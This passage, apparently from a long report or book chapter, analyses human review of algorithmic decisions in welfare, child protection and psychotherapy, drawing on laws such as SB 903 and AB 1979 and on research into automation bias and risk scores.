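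Britain loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general restriction in the UK's version of Article 22 with a conditional permission. An organisation may let a system make a significant decision alone if it tells the person about the decision and allows them to comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, remain under a stricter rule. That rule would generally cover the disabled man's care assessment, but not a claim for help with rent that depended only on income and address. The Act is firmer than the GDPR's wording in one respect, since it counts a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement, and the clerk who clicks "approve" would not meet that standard.

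Human intervention after a decision protects people much less than review before it. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey gave people a right to such intervention, but Green points out that they must first suffer the harm, then know they have the right and find the time and money to use it. By then, a tenant who was refused help with rent may already have lost his home.

### State laws on AI in psychotherapy

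American states have been writing rules of this kind for counselling, and the rules vary widely. The table draws on the comparison in the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*.

| State | Chatbots offered to the public | Therapists' own use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Companies may not offer mental health chatbots or claim that AI can provide psychotherapy | Generally only administrative tasks |
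| Illinois | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | AI may draft treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them, but may not detect emotions or mental states |
| Colorado | Companies may offer chatbots but may not present them as therapists | AI may draft treatment plans if the clinician reviews and approves them |
| Utah | Allowed if the chatbot discloses that it is AI | Outside the chatbot law |

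The Illinois law gives therapists more freedom than Marketplace's summary suggested, because they can use AI for some clinical work if they approve the output. Maine treats therapists much as Colorado does. Colorado's law, HB26-1195, took effect in August 2026. From January 2027, a second Colorado law will stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy, though residents will still be able to use a chatbot.

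The rules in Illinois and Colorado depend on careful review. A therapist has to read the proposed plan, remember the client and notice what doesn't fit, but she could instead approve it after a glance. Nevada avoids that risk by ruling out most clinical uses, but its therapists may then miss problems that a good tool might have flagged.

Utah relies on disclosure and leaves the judgment to the client. Disclosure protects people who might mistake a chatbot for a human, which is a real danger because chatbots can claim to hold a therapist's licence. It does little for someone who knowingly turns to a chatbot because she can't get a therapist, since knowing that it's a machine doesn't help her tell good advice from bad.

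### California's veto

California nearly adopted a version of the review rule in 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the bill passed the state Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary of the legislative session, describes the final text of SB 903, which would have barred companies from marketing chatbot services as therapy. The bill would also have barred AI from holding therapeutic conversations with patients unless the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it for that use. It would have required a licensed professional to review and approve any diagnosis, treatment plan, reading of a patient's emotions or judgment of urgency that AI produced. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) analysed the earlier,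 stricter June text, which would have banned AI from detecting emotions or judging urgency even with a professional's approval.

The bill's sponsors included associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, and a health workers' union. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, quoted him as saying that AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". It also released a statement in which the California Psychological Association argued that a chatbot lacks the clinical judgment, accountability and human connection that psychotherapy requires. Supporters could also argue that the bill is fair, because California bars people without a licence from calling themselves psychologists, and the American Psychological Association told federal regulators in 2024 that the same prohibition should apply to chatbots. The committee's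 analysis also cites several lawsuits in which parents blame chatbots for serious harm to their children.

Some of these groups represent people whose work AI might replace, so they had a financial interest in the bill. But the health professions were divided over it. The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association opposed it, along with the state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group.

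Opponents mostly argued that staff were in short supply. Canadian Lawyer's *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* quotes TechNet's California director as saying that every county in the state was short of behavioural health workers. In his view, the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of the intake and screening tools that help patients get care sooner. Newsom similarly objected that the bill's definitions were so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools, and he singled out the requirement for direct approval of "routine screening determinations".

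Suppose a clinic gets 200 new patients a week and a tool sorts them by urgency. If a clinician spends five minutes checking each result, the checks take nearly 17 hours a week, almost half of a full-time job that could have gone to treating people. That is a serious loss in a county with too few clinicians. But checking only the cases marked urgent would miss the tool's most dangerous mistake, which is marking a suicidal patient as routine. A clinician could save time by checking all the urgent cases and a random sample of the rest, though she would still miss some of these patients. SB 903 did not clearly allow for this, but a narrower bill could.

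On or just before the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Holland & Knight, it requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgment whenever AI output informs a patient's care. They may not let AI perform a licensed professional's functions by itself, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. Unlike SB 903, AB 1979 does not require a signature on every output. It also does little to regulate consumer chatbots, although companies that offer health care chatbots must follow the state's medical confidentiality rules. Padilla intends to reintroduce his bill in the session that opens in December 2026.

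### Green's objection to human oversight

Green believes that almost all of these laws rest on a mistake. Of his 41 documents, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise the worker's discretion to depart from the result, and 7 call for "meaningful" oversight. All 41 depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, but the great majority of the studies he reviewed suggest that people do this badly, following wrong advice and overriding good advice.

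He also gives a reason why better staff might not solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do. They then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. This argument is strongest where the reviewer has only the same information as the algorithm. A nurse who has just visited a man at home can tell that the program has left out his broken lift, even if the program is better at statistics.

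Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes people feel safe about systems they would otherwise reject. This objection would stand even if reviewers were somewhat better than he thinks. He argues that officials who don't trust an algorithm to run without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a risk score for reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in the score but let judges consider it at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, all the court's worries return. The court was reassured by a case in which the score made no difference, which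 is not evidence that the score is safe when it does affect a sentence. That problem remains even if, as a defender of the court could argue, a score might properly tip a few close cases.

Agencies can also point to the human reviewer to deflect criticism of an algorithm while still promoting its benefits. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers get. According to Green, the service praises the algorithm's precision and objectivity, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when critics raise its limitations.

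When something goes wrong, the reviewer is the nearest person to blame. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had investigated carelessly, but they had not chosen to buy the system. The child-welfare workers who feared a risk score would be used against them were worried about being blamed in the same way.

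In 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected health workers from retaliation for following or rejecting an AI system's advice. The bill would also have stopped developers and health providers from escaping liability by arguing that a professional should have overridden the output. Newsom wrote that its standard of proof was impractical and that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge complaints under the bill. From January 2027 California clinicians must exercise independent judgment when they use AI, and without AB 2575 a vendor whose product gives bad advice can still argue that the clinician failed to exercise that judgment.

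A legislature that wants human review could avoid putting all the blame on the reviewer by dividing responsibility in law. The June version of SB 903, for example, made an employer responsible for ensuring that any AI it chose for its therapists complied with the bill. The therapist was responsible for using the AI in a clinically appropriate way, and was fully responsible only if she had chosen it herself.

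### Justification and public approval

Green proposes that agencies satisfy two requirements before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. He does not want them to let algorithms run without human reviewers.

The agency first has to justify the system in writing. Some uses should be off limits however accurate the software is, and he would include police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency should consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judging by rigorous tests and by whether outsiders can inspect it. If a decision needs little discretion, as renewing a parking permit might, and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the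 agency should add the algorithm only if research shows it helps them.

If people will use the algorithm to make decisions, the agency must also show that the two work well together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary volunteers, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the professionals who would use the tool. After launch, the agency should keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group than another.

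The public, or an elected body, then has to approve the agency's report before the system goes live. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's consent. State and federal agencies could publish their proposals and answer public comments, as they already do for new regulations.

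For the nurse's program, this would have let disabled people and their nurses ask before the launch why nobody would be able to change the hours, and the managers who made that choice would have had to defend it. But even after a system is approved, a man whose circumstances nobody at the meeting imagined still needs someone who can change his result this month.

Public approval should also have to meet the standard of evidence that Green sets for human review. He acknowledges that involving the public properly in such decisions remains an open challenge. Public approval could also create a false sense of security, because a council may approve a system after a thinly attended meeting on the vendor's promise of savings, and the agency can then point to the vote when people complain.

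### What would make review work

The best reply to Green is that his evidence comes mostly from reviewers who lacked what they needed. If an overworked official with no training misses errors, it doesn't follow that a trained one with half an hour would. The EDPS paper accepts most of his diagnosis and cites his work, but it treats human review as something that organisations can repair, alongside other safeguards. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues:

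- The reviewer has the means to intervene and override the system.
- She has the information she needs to understand and evaluate its output.
- She has agency, meaning that she is really free to disagree.
- Her intentions fit the job, so that she is trying to prevent harm and not just to clear the queue.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

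The EDPS therefore directs most of its remedies at the organisation, which should give reviewers enough time, train them on real examples of the system's failures, and protect those who disagree with it. Where there is no emergency, it can also ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the system's. Outside auditors should check how often staff simply go along with the output. In Spain, an audit of a system that scores domestic violence risk found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because officers ought to agree with an accurate system most of the time.

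Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners look at, and tells them straight away whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends this method for keeping reviewers alert, and it would also measure how many errors they catch. Suppose a benefits office added 50 invented claims with wrong results to a month's work and its staff caught 20. If the program gets about 40 in every 1,000 real claims wrong, and staff catch real errors at the same rate, they would correct 16 and miss 24. They could miss more, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. But the office would have some of the evidence that Green complains nobody collects, and it could see whether more time or training helped staff catch more errors.

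Green answers that such measures help but have limits. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. If the system itself is unjust, good review also does some harm, because it makes it harder to argue that the agency shouldn't use the system at all. The EDPS agrees that a reviewer cannot make up for a defective system. It also describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux, very close to the first half of Green's plan, that would require organisations to justify their systems in detailed reports and publish the results of tests on their human oversight.

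The main remaining disagreement is over what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would presume that human review doesn't work until an agency proves it does, and would not let a system that depends on it launch before then. This seems right for a new system that could take away someone's care or income. It is less helpful for one that has been running for years, where even an ineffective reviewer may be the only person in a position to notice that something has gone badly wrong. In that case, the agency can keep the reviewer and give her more time, as long as it stops citing her presence as proof that the system is safe.

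Good review may also use up the savings that justified the software. The EDPS suggests that a second person check critical decisions. In the agency with 2,000 assessments a month, two reviewers spending half an hour each on every assessment would need 2,000 hours a month. If staff took an hour per assessment before the program, it would save them no time, and the agency would have to show that its decisions had improved.

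## Human feeling and prejudice compared with machine error

A human reviewer is worth paying for only if her judgment improves on the program's. She may know things that aren't in the program's data, but she also has moods, favourites and bad days. The program has none of these, though some of its errors come from the moods and prejudices of the workers who supplied its data.

### Emotional bias, noise and useful unease

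Suppose a nurse visits two men who need the same amount of help at home. One makes her tea and the other swears at her. If she gives the polite man more hours because she likes him, that is emotional bias. Sympathy can cause this bias as easily as dislike. Fear can also cause it, as when a social worker orders an investigation mainly because she fears being blamed if a child dies.

Noise, or unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, can arise without feeling. One nurse might give a man 28 hours of care and an equally experienced colleague might give him 34 just because they read the guidance differently. Passing moods add to noise, because a nurse's bad day harms whichever clients she happens to see. If her irritation always falls on the same kind of client, it is prejudice, and it won't average out over the year.

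Other feelings carry information about the case. A mother may answer every question well and still leave a caseworker uneasy, perhaps because the caseworker half noticed the child looking at his mother before each answer. The caseworker can treat her unease as a reason to ask one more question, then base her decision on the answer. If she writes "high risk" without asking, she can't tell whether the unease came from the child's behaviour or the mother's accent.

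Some evidence suggests that workers' doubts are worth following up. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. In about half the cases, the team's notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as the word "unclear" or a question mark. When teams worked without an algorithm, the children in those cases later had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment. The difference was small relative to the variation among children (0.09 standard deviations). A question mark may also record a missing fact rather than a worker's feeling.

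Caseworkers' manner also affects what applicants tell them. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Americans who had failed at least once to get food benefits. Supportive caseworkers encouraged them to be honest about their finances, while hostile ones made them feel like criminals. Some participants expected to feel "watched less" by a chatbot, but they had tried one only during the interview, so they were guessing how they would respond to one in a real application.

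### How much depends on who decides

In one American state, first-time applicants for food benefits call a statewide number for their interview and speak to whichever caseworker answers. Cook and East (2023), in *The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work*, used this as a natural experiment. Among people who applied at the same time and in the same category, chance decided who got which caseworker, so lasting differences between caseworkers' approval rates must come from the caseworkers themselves.

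The average approval rate was 51%. A caseworker one standard deviation more generous than average raised an applicant's chance by 1.4 percentage points. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 28 would therefore get benefits from a fairly generous caseworker but not from a fairly strict one. The difference was still there two years later, which means that many of those who lost out did not reapply and succeed.

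This is milder than the "benefits roulette" that Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, where the outcome may depend more on the official than on the facts. But Cook and East measured only the lasting differences between caseworkers, not how much one caseworker varies from day to day, so the total noise is probably larger.

Emotional bias may have little to do with the differences in caseworkers' approval rates. Caseworkers enter the applicant's details, and the state's computer system determines eligibility from them. About 40% of first-time applicants never complete the process, and the caseworkers with high approval rates were more likely to help people finish. Even with eligibility calculated automatically, applicants still depended on a caseworker's willingness to chase a missing payslip.

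Kugelmass (2016), in *Sorry, I'm Not Accepting New Patients*, tested directly for prejudice by leaving voicemail messages asking 320 psychotherapists for an appointment. Each therapist heard from one caller who sounded Black and one who sounded white, both of the same social class. Princeton University's *Calls for help* (2016) explains that names and accents suggested race, while vocabulary, grammar and accent suggested class. Kugelmass tested the recordings beforehand to check that listeners would pick up these cues.

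The therapists, all in New York City, offered appointments to 28% of white middle-class callers and 17% of Black middle-class callers, according to the American Sociological Association's *Study Finds Evidence of Racial and Class Discrimination Among Psychotherapists*. Working-class callers of either race received offers 8% of the time. The gap was widest for weekday evenings, the times most in demand. KQED, a California broadcaster, reported that 20% of white middle-class women who asked for an evening appointment got one, compared with 1% of Black working-class men.

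Therapists' full schedules help explain why so few callers succeeded, but they don't explain the racial gap, because the same therapists heard from callers of both races. The class comparison is weaker because middle-class and working-class callers rang different therapists. Some therapists may have assumed that a working-class caller couldn't pay or would miss sessions. That would be a judgment about money rather than dislike, but the caller would still go without help. The experiment covers only the first contact in one city, not how therapists treat the patients they accept.

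*Gender Identity, Race, and Ethnicity-based Discrimination in Access to Mental Health Care*, a 2023 paper on a similar experiment, suggests that discrimination may be especially strong in this field because providers have more discretion over whom they accept. A booking system that gave the next free appointment to whoever asked first would remove that discretion without artificial intelligence.

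Some striking evidence of emotional bias comes from the courts. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) compared juvenile sentences in one American state between 1996 and 2012 with the results of a prominent college football team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game it was expected to win. Surprise wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games expected to be close. The effect came from judges who had earned their bachelor's degrees at the team's university.

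The ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds* gives figures from an earlier draft. The average sentence, counting probation and custody, was 513 days, and a surprise loss added about 35. ThinkProgress' *Black defendants punished harsher after a judge's favorite football team loses* reports that Black juveniles received 46 extra days and white juveniles 8. A passing mood combined with a lasting prejudice, because the judges' disappointment lengthened sentences mainly for Black juveniles.

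A football result can't change the facts of a burglary, so this is unusually clear evidence that a feeling changed the outcome. But strong teams seldom lose games they are expected to win, so the estimate depends on a small number of weeks. The figures for particular groups of judges and defendants are even less certain. A judge's sentence also differs from a nurse's assessment or a counsellor's advice, so the effect may not be the same size there.

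None of these studies compares people with a formula on the same cases, but a large older literature does. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies in which clinicians and statistical rules predicted the same outcomes in health or human behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians did so in 6% to 16%. Clinicians compared even less well when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting the client is the human's main advantage.

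Critics object that clinicians in such studies often lacked information they would have in practice and could not ask their usual follow-up questions. The studies also tested predictions of what would happen to people, which is only part of deciding what would help them. Both objections are fair, but much of the result still holds. A clinician who claims to add something to a rule should be able to show it on real cases.

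### When the lower error is the worse result

A system can be more accurate on average and still treat clients worse. One common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, which squares the error in each case and takes the average. It splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias in this formula means the average error, whatever its cause, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose that an agency's assessors set weekly hours of home help. On average they give 2 hours less than clients need, with a spread of 6. A new tool gives every client exactly 6 hours less than he needs. (All the numbers are invented, and the last three rows assume that the assessors' errors follow a bell curve.)

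| | Assessors | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2 hours short | 6 hours short |
| Spread of errors | 6 hours | 0 hours |
| Mean squared error | 4 + 36 = 40 | 36 + 0 = 36 |
| Clients who get too little | 63 in 100 | 100 in 100 |
| Average weekly hours that clients go without | 3.5 | 6 |
| Clients more than 12 hours short | 5 in 100 | None |

The tool has the lower error, so an agency that looked only at the third row would choose it and leave every client short of help. The tool scores better because the measure treats an hour too many as equal to an hour too few. For a disabled man, an extra hour is a small luxury, but a missing hour may mean that nobody gets him out of bed.

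The tool's one real advantage is that it leaves nobody more than 12 hours short. If a larger shortfall puts people in hospital, while one of 6 hours only makes them miserable, someone could reasonably prefer the tool despite the other results in the table.

Errors that all go in the same direction are harder to correct, mainly because they are harder to notice. If the assessors gave one person 24 hours and a neighbour with the same needs 34, the first would have an obvious reason to complain on finding out. The tool gives both the same wrong number, so they can't discover the error by comparing awards.

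Second opinions also reduce noise. If two assessors judged each client independently and the agency took the average, the noise² would fall from 36 to 18 and the total error from 40 to 22, below the tool's 36. A client who was given 6 hours too few and asked for a new assessor would have a 3 in 4 chance of getting more, whereas running the tool again would produce the same answer.

Once somebody finds the tool's error, the agency can remove it by adding 6 hours to every result, whereas retraining the assessors to remove their 2-hour bias would leave all of their noise. But finding the error requires a measurement of need that doesn't depend on the tool. After a few years, the tool will have made most of the awards in the agency's records, and checking it against those awards will show perfect agreement. The tool also saves the agency 4 hours per client each week compared with the assessors,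 so the agency has little financial reason to look for the error.

### When consistency is worth having

Consistency is most useful where outsiders can check the result against a known standard. If the law entitles a couple with a given income to a given sum, an advice charity can do the calculation itself and quickly find an error that runs consistently in one direction. Consistency is also valuable where large errors do far more harm than small ones, or where people's decisions vary with accent and skin colour, as the therapists' did. It is much less useful where nobody can say what the right answer was, because the agency may only be making the same mistake more reliably.

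Software can also reduce noise without making the decision. Magesh and colleagues built a language model for officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. It suggested points to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant and the former employer, and the officials could edit or delete them. In a randomised trial on past cases, officials with the tool worked no better or faster than those without it, but the tool may have reduced the variation between officials. That would be a modest benefit, since a claimant shouldn't be refused payment because an official forgot to ask why she resigned.

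The same trial shows how easily an agency could overestimate such a tool. The officials rated it highly, and its questions were much better than those in the historical records. Only comparison with a control group showed that people without the tool did equally well.

### How people's judgments get into the scores

The invented tool was 6 hours short for no stated reason. In real systems, errors that consistently go in one direction often start with the people who recorded the data. The Washington Assessment of Risk Model is a form that child-welfare caseworkers use to rate a family's problems. More than 30 American states have adopted it, and developers have reused it in more complex algorithms.

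In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) re-examined data from 2,000 cases in Washington State. They built a model to predict the overall rating of risk to the child from the other ratings on the form. The strongest predictor was the caseworker's rating of the parents' "cooperation with agency". Each step up in that risk rating raised the odds of a higher overall rating by about half.

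A parent may refuse to cooperate because she is hiding something or because the last investigator frightened her children, and the cooperation rating doesn't record which. The finding shows how a worker's opinion of a parent can become a number that looks objective. A model trained on thousands of such ratings can then apply the same penalty to families those workers never met. The finding doesn't show that uncooperative parents are safe, because caseworkers also made the overall risk rating that the model was predicting.

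The ratings also conflicted with the same caseworkers' notes. In 31.5% of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no such risk. In 45% of the cases where the notes mentioned no risk from a child's inability to protect himself, the form recorded that risk as at least moderate. Some mismatches have innocent explanations. For example, a child may have suffered abuse, but his mother has since made sure that the abuser can't reach him. An algorithm that uses only the form will not have that information.

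The choice of what to predict can also introduce prejudice. The first version of the risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, partly predicted whether someone would report the family again. According to the county's own review of the evidence, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county later dropped that part because a family could score high for reasons unrelated to serious maltreatment. For example, a feuding neighbour can report a family several times when no child is in danger. The county now predicts removal from home, which is more serious but still a decision that officials and courts make.

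Funders also influence which facts agencies collect and which tools they buy. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), a two-year study of an agency, describes a field short of money and staff. Agencies can get more grants if they invest in evidence-based programmes, and more federal money if they install a new data system.

Budgets could also change individual entries in case records. If an agency pays foster parents more for a child with higher recorded needs, a caseworker who fears losing a good foster home has a reason to overstate the child's needs. A model trained on those records will learn the effects of the pay scale along with the children's needs.

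Language models offer an alternative to the forms because they can read the case notes directly. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested this with a large Canadian child-welfare agency. They used a model to track whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans, and chose Llama 3.1 because it can run on an organisation's own computers, which keeps the notes private. The model could help with routine progress, but it failed to detect the developments staff most wanted help with, which take social work training to recognise.

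Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models that run locally would probably do better. But if the weakness persists, the resulting errors will mostly affect families with complicated lives. Replacing the caseworker's form with a language model also doesn't guarantee fairness, because chatbots can show stigma too.

### Race and the Allegheny score

Black people make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of the reports to its child-protection office involve a Black child. The county scores each report from 1 to 20. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculates what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score and nobody else. The analysis uses scores that the county recalculated after a fault in the originals. The table covers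 only reports on which staff had a choice.

| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the score | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Score alone, 2016–18 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the score, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The score alone would have more than doubled the gap, but the workers' decisions brought it back to about its previous level. The researchers recalculated these figures after the county sent them better data. Their first analysis found a gap of 20 points under the score alone and 9 points after the workers' decisions, so the main finding did not change.

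A second finding did not hold up. At first the score alone seemed 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers, but on the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues credit the workers with reducing the score's disparity, but the workers may not have been trying to correct for race. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the 2020 study of the same hotline, found no sign that workers were more willing to follow the score for one race than for the other. If they investigated 63% of high-scoring children and 23% of the rest, regardless of race, the racial gap in investigations would be about 7 points, because more Black children had high scores and the workers often didn't act on them.

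The comparison also depends on which scores lead the county to investigate. Investigating every high-scoring child would have covered 58% of all the children, more than the workers investigated. The highest band, labelled "mandatory", contained 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children. Investigating only that band would have produced a gap of 11.7 percentage points, smaller than 17.9 but still larger than the workers' gap.

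Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the score-only comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to use the score without staff. They compared reports from before and after the county introduced the score in August 2016, using data from 2010 to 2020. Before the score, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child. The score reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

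Some of the original gap could have reflected real differences in danger, since poverty is more common among Black families and is linked to maltreatment. But Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the score was introduced, staff were 9 to 10 points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. Workers then began to differ less from one another in how they treated the two groups, which suggests that the score also reduced noise.

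Two of the three authors helped to develop the score, and other changes in the county after 2016 could have affected the results. But they checked that the trends for Black and white children were similar beforehand, and for removals they also used a comparison group that the score didn't affect. Their estimate is more favourable than that of Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, who counted children over a shorter period and found a small change, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. In both sets of figures, the racial gap was no wider when workers had the score than when they didn't.

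### Field experiments with a risk score

Grimon and Mills ran the most informative experiment on whether a risk score helps children. For 17 months, a computer randomly split families reported to the Colorado county into two groups, with 4,681 children in total. Teams could see risk scores for only one group, and they were free to ignore them. The scores were based on each family's history with child welfare and did not include the new allegation.

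The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score (about 0.13 per child, compared with 0.17). If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, which Grimon and Mills prefer, was 0.05 standard deviations lower among the same children, a difference that chance alone would match or exceed just under 5% of the time.

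The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of those with high scores, so they did not get this result by following the score. They seem to have chosen better within each level of risk. Children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving more attention for what was new in the report. The notes partly support this, because teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, including those where the team had recorded its uncertainty, so if this explanation is right, the score helped people act on their doubts.

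There are several reasons to treat these findings with caution. The January 2025 version of the paper by Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injuries, but the February 2026 version reports 21%. Earlier drafts also reported strong evidence that the score narrowed differences in harm between groups of children. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software error and say the narrowing could be due to chance. Only 170 of the children were Black, too few for firm conclusions about race. The experiment is also part of a research programme led by two developers of the Allegheny score, although neither the developers nor the caseworkers controlled the hospital records used as a measure.

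A newer trial also found benefits, but its staff used the score differently. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while lower-risk cases changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Part of the fall may be because children in foster care no longer live in the homes that people were reporting.

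Neither trial used the score alone to make decisions, which would have been illegal in Colorado. Grimon and Mills used their data to estimate the results of doing so, and concluded that teams with the score probably did better on both harm and fairness. This estimate is weaker evidence than the experiment because it depends on assumptions about how children would have fared under decisions that nobody made.

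## Whether workers notice when the machine is wrong

The Colorado social workers in Grimon and Mills's experiment seem to have improved on the risk score they were shown, but other workers may not do as well. Human review improves decisions only if staff reject wrong results more often than right ones. Psychologists have studied for decades whether pilots and doctors do this. The results of the main experiments on public service work seem to conflict, partly because the experiments tested different things.

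### Complacency and automation bias

A care assessor who stops opening files because the tool has been right for six months shows automation complacency. If she accepts the tool's "low need" rating as proof that a man can wash himself, instead of asking his daughter, she shows automation bias, because the rating has replaced her own search for evidence. The two often occur together.

Both lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a benefits officer stops a man's payments because a program wrongly flagged him for fraud. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when the officer leaves a mother's award unchanged because the program didn't flag her case, even though a letter in her file says she has lost her job. Agencies will probably hear more about errors of commission, because the man will call when his payments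 stop, while the mother may never learn that she was due more.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide automation bias into a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a worker follows the system without looking at easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, she knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence. They find the strong form more troubling because the worker has handed over a judgment she had a duty to make.

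In one example of the strong form, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three people. The crews had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong, but they still acted on its classification of the aircraft as threats.

The distinction affects which remedies could work. Putting the letter at the top of the benefits officer's screen might be enough if she never saw it, but a better screen won't help if she read it and still trusted the program.

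Under either definition, the worker must have had contrary evidence available. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which are the fault of whoever set the workload.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained complacency and automation bias as two results of trusting a system too much. In their account, people with several tasks can't watch all of them closely, so they pay less attention to the reliable ones.

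Checking less carefully is often a sensible use of time, which is why it is hard to prevent. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 cases a week and needs 15 minutes to check one properly. If the program gets 1 case in 10 wrong, she finds an error for every two and a half hours of checking. If it gets 1 in 100 wrong, she finds one every 25 hours, and most people would start to skim. She then finds even fewer errors, so the program looks better to her than it is, and she has less reason to go back to checking. But about one client a week still gets a wrong result, and she gets little practice at recognising errors.

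According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias is worse when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. A screen that shows "refuse" is therefore riskier than one that lists the applicant's income and missing documents. The bias also tends to be worse when the system doesn't show a confidence level for each case, and it varies with workload, time pressure and who is accountable for the result.

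A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan. Researchers had previously thought the bias came mainly from doing several tasks at once. Giving a reviewer fewer other duties may help, but it won't solve the problem.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from over-relying on automation. In a study of mammogram reading by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. But Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that experienced airline pilots made more errors of omission than less experienced ones.

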